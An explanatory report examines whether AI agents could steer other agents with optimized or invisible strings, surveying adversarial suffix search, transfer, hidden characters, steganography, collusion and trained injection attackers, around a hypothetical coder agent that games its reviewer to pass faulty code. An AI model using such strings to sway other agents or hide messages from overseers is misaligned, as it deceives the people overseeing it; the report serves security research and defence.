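# Can AI agents steer other AI agents with optimized strings that humans cannot read?

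## What would it mean for one AI agent to steer another with an unreadable string?

Language models sometimes react strongly to text that means nothing to a person. Researchers have known this since at least 2023 and have mostly treated it as a security problem, in which a human attacker uses a search program to find a string of junk characters that gets a chatbot to ignore its rules, then pastes it in. But AI agents now also read one another's messages. In principle, one agent could change another's behavior by sending it a string that a person reading the log would see as noise, or not see at all.

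A language model is a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next and adding it to the text so far. It processes text as tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) explains that the full list of tokens is fixed before training starts, and that a program called a tokenizer converts text into tokens and back.

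The model's input is a sequence of tokens, and it can process any sequence. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a fairly typical size, there are 10^100 possible strings of twenty tokens. Almost all of them are gibberish to a human reader, but the model makes a prediction from every one.

An agent is a language model that acts over many steps, using tools such as a browser, a code runner or a message channel. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes the loop that sets an agent apart, in which it plans, acts, observes the outcome and repeats. It might observe a web page, an error message or a file from another agent, all of which reach the model as tokens, much as the user's instructions do.

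That makes prompt injection possible, in which text placed in material an agent reads gets it to follow someone else's instructions. The text can be invisible to people. *AI Agent Traps*, by Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues, cites a test by Verma and Yadav on 280 web pages with instructions hidden in parts of the page code that a browser doesn't display. The instructions altered 15 to 29 percent of the summaries, depending on the model.

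### A planner, a coder and a reviewer

A multi-agent pipeline is a group of agents that pass messages or files to one another to finish a task. Suppose a company runs one with three agents. The planner turns a customer's request into a specification, the coder writes the program, and the reviewer approves the program or sends it back.

Real pipelines look a lot like this. In March 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described one with a planner, a "generator" that wrote the code and an "evaluator" that clicked through the finished application and graded it. The agents communicated by writing files for one another to read and answer. If the work fell below a threshold on any criterion, the evaluator failed it and the generator got a list of faults. Reid and colleagues, who consulted a selection of companies in mid-2026, found that deliberately connected agents were still rare outside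 coding.

Now suppose the coder gains if the reviewer approves bad code. This doesn't require a human sort of motive. The company might train the coder by reinforcement learning, which makes a model's outputs more likely when they earn a higher score. If the score depends on the reviewer's verdict, training rewards anything that raises the approval rate, including both fixing bugs and fooling the reviewer.

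Suppose the coder has written a login page that accepts expired passwords, and the reviewer's job is to catch that. An overseer is the person, or the system acting for a person, who checks what the agents say and do. Here the overseer is an engineer who reads some of the messages between the coder and the reviewer, with help from a monitor, a program that flags trouble. The coder would be steering the reviewer if it used the text the reviewer reads to change the reviewer's verdict, against the reviewer's assigned task.

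A reviewer can approve bad code without being steered. In Anthropic's early runs, the evaluator would find real faults, then "talk itself into deciding they weren't a big deal" and approve the work, even though nobody was trying to fool it. Showing that one agent steered another therefore requires checking whether the reviewer would have approved the login page without the suspicious message.

### Five messages the coder could send

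The simplest option is open persuasion. The coder writes that expired passwords are outside the specification, that the customer needs the page today, and that a later release will fix the problem. Some of this may be false, but the overseer can read the argument and disagree with it.

The coder could instead attach an optimized string, a token sequence found by search or training for its effect on a model. It might be a code comment made of word fragments and stray punctuation, found by trying many variations and keeping whatever made "approved" a more likely answer. This process doesn't select for readability, so the result often means nothing to people. The best-studied kind is the adversarial suffix, which goes at the end of a readable request and makes a model comply with it. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) reports near-perfect success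 for one such attack on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and "meaningful transfer" to closed ones. Transfer means that a string optimized against one model also works on another, which matters because the coder may have no access to the reviewer's internals.

A third possibility is steganography, hiding a message inside text that reads as ordinary. For example, the coder's summary of its changes might look dull and correct while the first letters of its sentences spell "approve". (Real schemes can be much subtler.) This works only if the reviewer knows where to look and goes along with what it finds, so descriptions of the threat in the security literature tend to involve two bad actors. *SoK*, a survey of 197 works on multi-agent security (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), illustrates covert coordination with a pair of compromised agents. In an example from *Open Challenges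 in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025), two sabotaged agents chat with a human on a message board, apparently innocently, while secretly coordinating to deceive that person. Researchers call this secret collusion.

A private code is shorthand that agents develop between themselves and that outsiders cannot follow. After several hundred rounds together, the coder might write "type 4, as before", and both agents might take that to mean "known fault, let it through". The overseer can read the words but doesn't know what they stand for. Such a code could begin as a way to save space. Reid and colleagues list drift into "emergent shorthand" as a way oversight can fail, and their account doesn't require any agent to be hiding anything.

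Finally, the coder could send text that doesn't appear on a human's screen. Computers store writing using Unicode, a standard that gives every character a number, and some Unicode characters have no visible shape. These include the 256 variation selectors, which exist to adjust the look of the character before them. *Imperceptible Jailbreaking against Large Language Models* (2025) points out that they make no visible difference next to an ordinary letter. The model still receives them as tokens. Some control and formatting characters can also be invisible. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) tested 235 of them in a terminal, a text document and a spreadsheet-style file, and 130 left no visible trace in any of the three, though other programs may display some of those 130.

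### Does it look strange, and does the receiver have to help?

These messages fall fairly neatly into groups according to whether the text would look odd to a person and whether the receiver must cooperate by knowing the scheme and acting on it.

| Message from the coder | Looks strange to a person? | Needs the reviewer's cooperation? |
|---|---|---|
| Open persuasion | No | No |
| Optimized string | Usually | No |
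| Hidden message in normal prose | No | Usually |
| Private code | Usually | Usually |
| Invisible text | Not on an ordinary screen | Depends on what it carries |

*Reverse CAPTCHA* (Graves, 2026) tested the case in the last row by giving five OpenAI and Anthropic models trivia questions containing an invisible instruction to give a different answer. Across 8,308 outputs, whether the models followed the instruction depended almost entirely on how much help they had. With no tools and no hint that the instruction was there, they followed it at most 1.1 percent of the time. When they could run code but still had no hint, the rate was between 0 and 11 percent. When they could run code and were also given an explanation of the encoding, the rate reached 98 to 100 percent in the most susceptible combinations.

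So an honest reviewer would mostly ignore an invisible sentence unless something told it how to decode one. In Graves's tests, the decoding hints were in the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model, which a coder would not normally write. The hint is also ordinary readable text, so an overseer who checked the reviewer's instructions could find it. Graves interprets the high figures as measuring what models can decode when prompted, which seems right. They are a poor guide to how often a reviewer would follow such a message unprompted.

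However, invisible characters don't have to spell out a sentence. *Imperceptible Jailbreaking against Large Language Models* used them to build jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safety training. These jailbreaks work by altering the tokens the model receives, so the model has nothing to decode. Invisible strings like these belong with the optimized strings, but they don't look like noise, which is the main drawback of the others.

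Hidden messages and private codes depend on the reviewer's cooperation, so the company can do much to prevent them by choosing a reviewer with no history with the coder and no stake in its success. That does much less against an optimized string, which acts on the way the reviewer processes text. An honest reviewer that has never encountered the coder before can still give the wrong verdict. However, a comment full of word fragments is easy to notice if anybody looks.

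It is not completely safe to rely on a string's strangeness to reveal an attack. *Can an Individual Manipulate the Collective Decisions of Multi-Agents?* (2025) studied attacks on groups of agents that reach a decision together, and found that the adversarial responses were often grammatical and plausible. The study showed 48 of them to ten people, who agreed with almost none on a task about spotting harmful content and nearly 30 percent on a task about whether two texts mean the same thing. Responses that people found unconvincing could still mislead the agents. The sample is tiny, but it suggests a middle ground between persuasion and noise, where text affects a model far more than its content deserves, yet an engineer skimming the log might see only a weak argument from the coder.

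### Who makes the string

Nearly all the evidence on optimized strings comes from humans attacking models. A researcher or criminal picks a target, searches for a string that works on it and plants that string where the target will read it. The concern here is strings that an agent comes up with itself, so results about human attackers only partly apply.

Yang and colleagues sort attackers by where they start. An attacker may control outside content such as a web page, come in as an ordinary user, control one of the participating agents, or control shared machinery such as the message router. The coder in the example has the same position as an agent controlled by an attacker, but its behaviour comes from its own training and situation.

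The same tokens in the same context have the same effect on the reviewer whether a person or the coder typed them, so human-made attacks are decent evidence of how easily a reviewer can be steered. They are much weaker evidence about the coder, because a human attacker brings a goal, a search program, plenty of computing time and often a copy of the target model, and the coder might have none of these. In an in-between case, an agent with a browser finds a string that a human has published and reuses it. That agent doesn't need to run its own search, but the string still has to work on this particular reviewer.

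### The four conditions

Four things must all be true for the coder to get its login page approved with an unreadable string without anyone noticing. Later sections examine whether each one holds.

1. The sender has a reason. Something in the coder's training, goals or instructions has to favour approval over good code. A score that depends on the reviewer's verdict would do it, but many pipelines have no such score.

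2. The sender can find the string. It might run a search, learn to write such strings directly, stumble on one during training, or copy one. A model that is good at writing persuasive English is not necessarily any good at this.

3. The receiver responds to it. Here the target keeps moving. An update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that prompt-injection attacks succeeded less and less often over the course of 2025. In a simulated marketplace from Microsoft, smaller models such as GPT-4o were vulnerable to prompt injection while Claude Sonnet 4.5 was nearly immune, although in a larger network of agents even GPT-5 struggled. These results cover prompt injection in general, so they don't settle how today's models handle unreadable strings in particular.

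4. The overseer cannot tell. The string may look normal, or be invisible, or look like the other junk that fills software logs. Or the overseer may simply not be reading. Reid and colleagues warn that agents can produce more activity than human reviewers can meaningfully check, and in that case even an obvious string could slip past.

The coder can steer another agent undetected only if all of these conditions hold. Meeting the fourth probably makes the second harder, because a coder limited to strings that look normal has fewer to choose from. Training toward a score could both give the coder a reason to steer and help it find an effective string, since training rewards whatever works. The conditions don't show how often this happens outside the laboratory. Evidence for that has to come from what agents have actually done to one another, in cases such as the 2026 incident at Hugging Face,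 a site where developers share AI models.

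## Why can text that means nothing to people change what a model does?

A language model can make a prediction from any sequence of tokens, readable or not, because it is a mathematical function. It takes the sequence and returns the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. After "The capital of France is", a good model puts most of the probability on "Paris". Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, write this as p(xₙ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₙ), the probability of the next token given the n tokens so far.

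Training adjusts the function until its predictions fit text written by people. Gibberish is rare in that text, so training does little to shape what the model predicts after it. The reviewer's reaction to a nonsensical code comment is mostly a side effect of what it learned from sensible ones.

Unreadable strings also vastly outnumber readable ones. If about 100 different tokens would keep a sentence readable at each point, then 100^20, or 10^40, of the 10^100 possible twenty-token strings are readable, which is one in 10^60. Any given readable string is probably much more likely to sway a reviewer than any given unreadable one, because the model learned from readable text. But there are so many more unreadable strings that a search which ignores readability will tend to find one of them.

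### Searching for a string that works

Researchers use optimization to find these strings, because trying strings at random would be hopeless. They choose a score that measures how well a string works, then change the string in small steps to improve the score.

In the login-page example, the string s sits in a code comment and the aim is for the reviewer to answer "approved". The usual measure is called the loss:

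L(s) = −log p("approved" | everything the reviewer reads, including s)

The loss falls as approval becomes more likely, from about 6.9 when the reviewer has a 0.1 percent chance of answering "approved" to about 0.1 when the chance is 90 percent. For a longer target, the search multiplies the probabilities of its tokens, each one given the tokens before it.

Finding the single token replacement that lowers the loss most would take a huge number of model runs. If s has twenty tokens and the vocabulary has 32,000, there are 640,000 possible replacements, and testing each one means running the model again. The gradient can narrow the search. The model represents each token as a list of numbers, and the gradient describes how the loss would change if those numbers changed slightly. Calculating it once gives a rough estimate for every possible replacement at every position. These estimates are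 often wrong, because swapping one token for another can change the numbers a lot. The search therefore uses them only to draw up a shortlist, then runs the model on a sample from it and keeps the replacement that gives the lowest loss.

This kind of search predates ChatGPT. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (2019), Wallace, Feng and colleagues found short token sequences, called triggers, that produced a chosen prediction when attached to any input from a dataset. For models that judge whether one sentence follows from another, the triggers cut accuracy from 89.94 percent to 0.55 percent on pairs where it does.

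Zou and colleagues brought the approach to chatbots in 2023 with a method called Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). Each round of GCG considers replacements at every position in the string, while AutoPrompt, a 2020 method, picks one position beforehand. When the goal was to make Vicuna-7B, an open chatbot, output an exact harmful sentence, AutoPrompt succeeded 25 percent of the time and GCG 88 percent. A run tried 512 replacements in each of 500 rounds, for a total of 256,000 trials, less than half the number needed to test every possible single replacement once.

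Zou and colleagues optimized their jailbreak suffixes only to make the model begin its answer by agreeing to the request. They reasoned that a model that starts to comply will usually continue. One suffix optimized on 25 harmful requests worked on 98 percent of 100 new requests to Vicuna-7B, and another worked on 84 percent for Llama-2-7B-Chat.

A reviewer that approves bad code has not really been jailbroken, since nobody asked it for forbidden content. *Shaping the Document, Not the Model* (2026) describes a closer case, in which optimized suffixes had to make a model answer a question using a fact planted in a passage. On one test, suffixes optimized for individual passages did this 98 to 100 percent of the time on versions of Llama, Mistral and Gemma, compared with 6 to 29 percent for random tokens. The same suffix rarely produced the planted answer when used with a different passage,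 so it seems to make the model rely on the passage rather than carry the answer itself.

The study also looked for one suffix per model that would work on any passage, and compared it with the best plain instruction. The suffix beat the instruction on Mistral, fell slightly short on Llama and lost on Gemma. So the coder might not gain any influence by using junk instead of a well-chosen English sentence, but the engineer wouldn't be able to read it.

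### Evil twins

Gibberish can also stand in for an ordinary request. In *Prompts have evil twins*, Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023) took normal prompts and searched for unreadable ones, which they called "evil twins", that lead a model to give similar answers.

They first needed a measure of how differently a model behaves under two prompts, and chose the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If p* is the original prompt, p is the candidate twin and d is an answer, then

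KL(p*‖p) = the average, over answers d that the model gives to p*, of log P(d | p*) − log P(d | p)

The divergence measures how much less likely the model's answers to the original prompt would have been under the candidate prompt. It is zero only if the two prompts give every answer the same probability.

To find a twin, the team had Vicuna-7B write 100 answers to the original prompt. They then used GCG to search for the prompt that makes those answers most likely, which is enough because the first term in the formula doesn't depend on the candidate prompt. GCG worked better from a sensible starting point, so the team also showed GPT-4 the 100 answers, asked it to guess the prompt, and used GCG to alter the guess token by token.

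Across 100 prompts, the twins made this way had a lower divergence than GPT-4's own guesses 92 percent of the time. Twins that GCG built from arbitrary tokens were only about level with GPT-4. Three of the published examples:

| Original prompt | Divergence of GPT-4's guess | Divergence of the unreadable twin |
|---|---|---|
| "Describe the star formation process." | 16.3 | 4.4 |
| "Name two ways to aerate soil." | 19.4 | 3.7 |
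| "Create a data model for a driver on a car-sharing platform" | 15.9 | 1.6 |

If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, a divergence of 4.4 means that a typical answer to the star question is about 80 times less likely given the twin than given the original. For GPT-4's guess, "What leads to the creation of new stars?", the factor is about 12 million.

GPT-4's guess is a perfectly good paraphrase, but the measure compares whole answers word for word, so a prompt that produces a correct answer in different words scores badly. GCG was also optimizing this exact measure, while GPT-4 was just guessing. The twins are therefore good at reproducing one model's particular wording, but they don't necessarily convey a request better than English does.

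The twins aren't pure noise either, because all five of the team's main examples keep at least one recognizable word from the original or from GPT-4's guess. The car-sharing twin, which has the lowest divergence of the five, keeps the whole phrase "data model for a driver".

Much of the apparent junk around these leftover words also contributes to a twin's effect. Melamed and colleagues replaced tokens one at a time with a placeholder meaning "unknown", and this generally disturbed the twins more than it disturbed the original prompts.

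### How much of the gibberish is really gibberish?

Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024), in *Evil twins are not that evil*, analyzed such strings more thoroughly. They optimized ten-token strings to make a model produce a particular continuation, then deleted, replaced and shuffled the tokens. Most of their detailed results come from 208 strings for Pythia-6.9B, an open model, and they found similar results on five other models.

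In 73 percent of the strings, at least one token could be deleted without changing the continuation. These tokens were probably there only because the search had to fill ten slots. The last token could almost never be deleted, and it tended to lead into the continuation much as it would in ordinary text.

The other tokens were a mixture of keywords and fillers. A filler could be replaced by many unrelated tokens, but a keyword only by a few, often related in meaning, such as "Iran" for "Tehran". In one case, changing "Phoenix" to "Toronto" in an otherwise unintelligible string changed the continuation from the largest city in Arizona to the largest city in Canada. The model seems to use the meanings of keywords much as it would in ordinary text, even without grammar.

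The conflict with the placeholder test is smaller than it looks. Rakotonirina and colleagues tried 10,000 common tokens in each position, while the earlier team tried only one unusual token. Most replacements did serious damage, but 76 percent of tokens had at least one substitute that changed nothing.

Ordinary English prompts behaved similarly. On average, the researchers could delete 61 percent of the tokens in an ordinary prompt without changing the continuation, and shuffling ruined both ordinary prompts and optimized strings. These results suggest that unreadable strings exploit the way models process all text, such as by relying heavily on the last token and a few keywords, which would be harder to fix than an isolated bug.

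The four authors also marked which tokens looked important. The tokens they picked had a median of 2 harmless substitutes, against 15 for the rest, so people can make some sense of these strings. But the authors were specialists and could see the continuation as well as the string, while an engineer skimming the coder's comments would have neither advantage.

In *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) make the stronger claim that models can understand noisy strings as a kind of language. They used two 7-billion-parameter models to search for garbled versions of short passages that the models could translate back into English. Then they gave the garbled passages to other models, with questions in plain English. The passages were about made-up things, so no model could answer from memory.

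GPT-4o answered 88 percent of the questions correctly from the garbled passages, compared with 98 percent from the originals. When the researchers only shuffled the words and added symbols, it answered 61 percent correctly. On simple arithmetic problems, where the relations between words matter more, it scored 95 percent with the original text, 53 percent with the garbled version and 25 percent with the shuffled one.

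Duan and colleagues argue that models pick out the relevant words, discount the noise and work out a plausible order, helped by the question that follows. This is impressive, but calling it "language" is an overstatement, because the garbled passages still contain words from the originals, and performance fell significantly when the team barred those words from the search. A patient person could probably decode some of these passages too.

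Something less familiar may also be going on. In *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025) studied optimized prompts on 17 open models of up to 3 billion parameters. The prompts relied on tokens that are rare in training data, and the researchers suspect that models have learned too little about these tokens to handle them stably. The researchers could also tell optimized prompts from natural ones with high accuracy from a small part of the model's internal activity, even though both kinds led to similar outputs. In chat-trained models, the activity for an optimized prompt and its natural counterpart started out similar, diverged in the middle layers and converged again in the last few.

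These strings have to convey a request, which is hard to do without some trace of its content. A jailbreak suffix only has to make the model more likely to comply, because the request is already there in plain English. The coder's string would be more like the suffix, since the reviewer already has the code and the instructions, and the string only has to influence the verdict. An overseer therefore shouldn't count on finding "approve" or "password" among the fragments.

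### Why the coder would need transfer

GCG needs the target model's weights to calculate gradients, but the coder can only send the reviewer messages and see its verdicts. This is true even if both agents run on the same commercial model, because an agent calling a model over the internet can't read its weights. The coder could try hundreds of strings on the reviewer directly, but every failure would leave more gibberish in the log. It would be less conspicuous to optimize a string on an open model and hope that it also works on the reviewer.

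In 2023, Zou and colleagues optimized suffixes on Vicuna and a related open model, Guanaco, then tried them on commercial chatbots. At least one of several suffixes worked for 86.6 percent of harmful requests to GPT-3.5 and 46.9 percent to GPT-4, but only 2.1 percent to Claude 2. The best single suffix optimized on both model families, by contrast, worked for 47.4 percent of requests to GPT-3.5. Zou and colleagues suggest that the GPT models may have been easy targets because Vicuna's training data included ChatGPT's answers.

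Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) tested 13 open models in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* and found that strings transferred between models much less consistently than earlier work had suggested. Models whose safety training used comparisons between better and worse answers were extremely hard to jailbreak, even with strings optimized directly on them. Models trained only to imitate good answers were highly susceptible.

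### What predicts transfer

Ball, Hasrati and colleagues published the most detailed study of the question, *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, in October 2025. They used GCG to make 10,000 suffixes for each of four open models, 100 for each of 100 harmful requests. They then tested each suffix on requests it had not been optimized for.

Their explanation centers on what earlier researchers called the refusal direction. When a model processes a request, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, known as activations. Subtracting the average activations for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones gives a direction that seems to represent refusal. Adding this direction to a model's activations makes the model refuse harmless requests, and subtracting it makes the model refuse harmful ones less often.

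Ball and colleagues measured how far each suffix pushed the activations away from refusal. When this push was considered alone, an increase of one standard deviation multiplied the odds of success by about 4 on Llama 3.2 and about 35 on Llama 2, with the other two models in between. A suffix made for one request was only slightly more likely to work on another request with a similar meaning, and similarity explained less than 5 percent of the variation on every model.

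The correlation could have another cause, so the team also changed the search to favor a bigger push. On Llama 3.2, this raised the success rate from 1.4 percent to at most 2.1 percent. The increase supports the explanation, but suffixes still rarely carried over on that model.

Most of this analysis covers transfer between requests within one model, but Ball and colleagues also looked at transfer between Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5. Suffixes optimized on Llama 3.2, the harder of the two to jailbreak, worked on Qwen more often than Qwen suffixes worked on Llama. The evil-twins team found a similar pattern with size. Twins optimized on larger Pythia models worked very well on smaller ones, but twins from smaller models did worse on larger ones. The evidence so far covers only one pair of models and one model family, but if the pattern holds more widely, a coder that practiced on a small open model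 would be at a disadvantage against a strong, carefully trained reviewer.

A jailbreak is also more likely to transfer when both models represent text internally in similar ways, according to *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025). Training a substitute model on the target's answers to harmless questions improved transfer, which would fit the suspicion about Vicuna and ChatGPT. This is a risk for pipelines because a coder that works with a reviewer for months sees many harmless answers, though it would still need the means to train a model on them. According to the same study, evaluations with weak judge models tend to overestimate transfer significantly, so some of the older success rates may be too high.

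Developers often make specialized models by fine-tuning, or further training, an existing base model. *One Leak Away* (2025) examined models fine-tuned from Llama-2-7B-Chat. Its predictors used only the base model's activations, and they predicted with about 75 percent accuracy whether a jailbreak would work on a fine-tuned version that they hadn't been trained on. So if a company builds its coder and reviewer on one open base model, anyone with a copy of that model can use it to help find weaknesses in both.

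None of this work measured approval of bad code. A reviewer may well have something like an "approve" direction that a string could push it along, but that is a guess based on the refusal results.

### How current models compare

As of late 2026, nearly all the models in these experiments are small, old or both. Vicuna and Llama 2 date from 2023. The newest models that Ball and colleagues tested came out in 2024 and have 1 billion and 3 billion parameters.

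Garbled requests carried over well to the commercial models of the time. Melamed and colleagues gave 100 twins optimized on Vicuna-7B to other models and had GPT-4 rate whether the responses answered the original prompt. The share with the top rating was 75 percent for Gemini Pro, 62 percent for GPT-4 and 36 percent for Claude 3 Haiku, compared with 71 percent for Vicuna-7B itself. Gemini Pro presumably did better than the model the twins were made for because a more capable model is better at guessing what a garbled request means. This susceptibility might therefore grow as models improve. It is also fairly harmless, since a model that can decode a garbled request can also refuse it.

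The coder would need strings that override a model's training, and these have mostly become less successful. *TAO-Attack* (2026), an improved version of GCG, optimized one suffix on Vicuna-7B and got 82 percent success on GPT-3.5 Turbo, but the rates stayed low on GPT-4 Turbo and two Gemini Flash models. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) tried suffixes from Mistral-7B on Gemma models and had no successes. Its direct searches also went much worse on Llama-3.1-8B than on Mistral-7B, with an average final loss of 1.9 compared with 0.05. But attackers are improving too. *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors* (2026) reports better transfer from searching across several dissimilar models at once.

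For recent commercial models, the closest evidence comes from optimized text that may be readable. *Trojan Hippo Bench* (2026) took attacks on agents' memory that had been optimized against GPT-5-mini and tested them unchanged on GPT-5. The success rate fell from 80 to 70 percent with one type of memory system and from 85 percent to zero with another, probably because the second system needs the injected text in a more exact format. An attack optimized against one model may therefore fail on another, even if both come from the same developer and model family.

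*Climbing the Hill* (2026) describes a language model trained to write prompt injections against GPT-5.6-Terra. After training, it succeeded within ten attempts 45 percent of the time. Against GPT-5.6-Sol, the most robust model in the same family, it succeeded 2.9 percent of the time on the first attempt and 7.3 percent within ten. The attacker had not been trained against Sol, so these figures may well understate what a determined attacker could do. Its success rates against Sol were highest on tasks involving GitHub, where programmers store and review code, at 7.9 percent on the first attempt and 16.7 percent within ten. An AI coder that submits work to the same reviewer every day would get many more than ten attempts.

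## Can a language model learn to write such strings itself?

The coder could get an unreadable string in three ways. Training could change its weights so that it writes effective strings directly. It could run a search program like GCG as a tool. Or it could compose a string in its context, without special training or a search tool. Researchers have trained models to write such strings and have had agents develop the searches, but with help that a coder in an ordinary pipeline would mostly lack. Almost nobody has tested whether a model can compose such strings unaided.

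### Training a model to write the strings

*RLPrompt* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2022) used reinforcement learning (RL) to train a small model to write prompts for harmless tasks, such as getting another model to label reviews as positive or negative. The small model wrote each prompt one token at a time. The other model then used the prompt to label some examples, and the prompt's score depended on how strongly that model favored the right labels. The training required no gradients from the labeling model.

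The resulting prompts were often ungrammatical gibberish. The score rewarded neither gibberish nor readability. The five-token prompts beat prompts written by people on every dataset in the main comparison, and they kept much of their effect when used on other models.

Deng and colleagues also saw that if the score were just the probability of the right label, training might find a prompt that makes the other model give every example the same label, so they designed a score that rewards getting each example right. A string that makes a reviewer approve every program would be the same kind of shortcut.

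*LLM STINGER* (Jha, Arora and Ganesh, 2025) used RL to train a small Gemma model to write jailbreak suffixes similar to seven published ones in its prompt. Training rewarded suffixes that worked and penalized failed ones that strayed too far from the published patterns. The trained model jailbroke Llama-2-7B-Chat on 89 percent of test questions, compared with 32 percent for GCG. On Claude 2 it succeeded on 52 percent, while no other method exceeded 2 percent. These figures are a bit high because a question counted as a success if either a new suffix or any of 38 saved ones worked. The model had also learned to vary known strings, which is easier than finding new ones.

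*SALSA* (Rajput et al., 2026) replaced RL with imitation. It trained a generator to produce suffixes like the 1,686 that GCG had found against three small open models. During training, the generator compresses each suffix into a set of numbers and learns to rebuild the suffix from them. Afterward, it can turn random numbers into a new suffix.

With 100 of these suffixes per harmful request, at least one worked on 96 percent of requests to Llama-2-13B-Chat and 45 percent of requests to GPT-4o, although none of the training data came from either model. On Llama, the success rate fell to 48 percent with 15 suffixes per request and 5 percent with one.

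Generating the 100 suffixes took 0.04 seconds, while a single GCG search took about six minutes. The generator is far smaller than any chatbot, so an agent with a collection of published suffixes and a little computing time could probably train a similar generator.

### AutoInject

In *Learning to Inject*, Chen, Zhang and Tramèr (2026) trained a model to steer agents rather than to jailbreak chatbots. Their system, AutoInject, was developed at ETH Zürich and released in February 2026. A Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, tiny by current standards, writes suffixes of up to 30 tokens.

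The main tests used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does banking, travel, office or Slack tasks for a user and comes across an attacker's instruction, for example in an email. The attack succeeds if the agent carries out the attacker's task. There are 949 pairs of a user's task and an attacker's task. AutoInject trains on one pair at a time and can query the target agent at most 260 times per pair.

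Most early suffixes fail, because success requires an exact action, such as sending an email to the right address. That is a problem for RL. AutoInject writes eight suffixes at a time and compares the reward R for each one with the rewards for the whole group:

advantage = (R − the group's average R) / the group's standard deviation of R

Training makes suffixes with a positive advantage more likely. If all eight suffixes fail and earn the same reward, none has an advantage over the others, so the model learns nothing from them.

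Chen and colleagues filled this gap with a comparison score. A judge model, usually GPT-4o-mini, looks at each new suffix next to the best one so far, reasons about which is more likely to work, and answers 1 if it prefers the new suffix or 0 if it doesn't. The comparison score is the probability that the judge gives to answering 1. The full reward is

R = 0.7 × (attacker's task done) + 0.3 × (user's task done) + γ × (comparison score)

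where γ starts at 0.8 and drops in steps to 0.1 once AutoInject has used half its queries. Suppose two early suffixes both fail, but the judge gives one a score of 0.7 and the other 0.2. Their rewards then differ by 0.4, and training can favor the more promising one.

AutoInject therefore partly learns to write what GPT-4o-mini judges to be a good attack. The judge's comparison score did seem to help. On the banking tasks, removing it cut the success rate against GPT-5-nano from 36.6 to 25.0 percent. Against GPT-4.1-nano, where attacks often succeed anyway, the rate fell only from 97.7 to 95.1 percent.

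The table compares AutoInject's success rates with those of the best human-written template and a simple random search. The search changes 30 percent of the tokens in its best suffix at random, keeps the change if the reward goes up, and repeats.

| Target | Best template | Random search | AutoInject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23.6% | 34.0% | 58.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 22.9% | 45.8% | 50.4% |
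| GPT-4.1-nano | 20.5% | 45.0% | 48.0% |
| GPT-5-nano | 1.6% | 4.8% | 11.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (banking only) | 5.7% | 7.6% | 12.6% |

The comparison with templates favors AutoInject, which gets up to 260 attempts at each pair, while a template is a single fixed message. The random search is a fairer baseline because it had the same budget and the same reward. AutoInject did much better than random search on Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-nano, but only slightly better on GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-nano. So on some of the weaker targets, most of the gain over templates came from trying many suffixes and keeping the best, rather than from training.

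AutoInject also succeeded on 7 of 32 pairs (21.9 percent) against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model hardened against prompt injection. The best template succeeded on one (3.1 percent). The pairs were chosen for difficulty, and because there were so few, the 95 percent confidence interval for AutoInject is wide, from 11 to 39 percent.

The team couldn't test Claude Haiku 4.5 in the same way, because it kept outputting clarifying questions before acting and AgentDojo is designed for agents that act immediately.

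### How much did the nonsense add?

Some of AutoInject's suffixes were strings of unrelated words and punctuation built around a repeated religious term. They could work on more than one task and more than one model. The most successful one worked on 70 of the 949 pairs with Gemini 2.5 Flash, 53 with GPT-4o-mini and 2 with GPT-5-nano. A suffix with similar fragments in a different order worked on 55 pairs with Gemini.

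However, AutoInject's suffixes always come after a readable instruction, which anyone reading the email could see. The suffixes make the agent more likely to obey that instruction. The study does not show a nonsense string conveying an instruction by itself.

The study is also inconsistent about the readable instruction. Its main text describes a direct instruction, but its appendix shows a longer message written as if it came from the user. Without any suffix, AgentDojo's direct instruction succeeded on about 5 pairs with Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the longer message on about 224. Taken at face value, the best nonsense string therefore either raised the success rate 14-fold or cut it by two-thirds, depending on which instruction the study used. On GPT-5-nano, both instructions succeeded more often alone than with any of the five nonsense strings the study lists.

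AutoInject also probably did not come up with the nonsense on its own. Its prompt included examples of adversarial suffixes that the researchers had asked Claude to write, and these were nonsensical sequences with special characters and repeated patterns. Chen and colleagues suspect that the recurring strings came from these examples. The judge was instructed to prefer "sophisticated" patterns such as encoding and obfuscation, which probably pushed training in the same direction.

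The coder might not need a readable instruction, since its string would only have to sway the reviewer's verdict, but nobody seems to have tested this.

### Trained attackers often write English

Learned attacks don't have to look like gibberish. In *RL-ATTACK*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to replace individual tokens in existing text, and the replacements look like typos. The network is mostly BERT, an older language model, and training adjusts only 0.6 million of its 109.5 million parameters. Within 20 queries, the attack cut accuracy to about 2 percent for classifiers that judge whether one sentence follows from another.

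For chatbots, the researchers saved money by training the network against a safety classifier and then using it on the real targets. The trained network did better than an untrained version in all six settings. In one example, a single misspelled word changed Llama 3 8B's response from a refusal to a harmful answer. An engineer would probably not notice a typo like that in a code comment.

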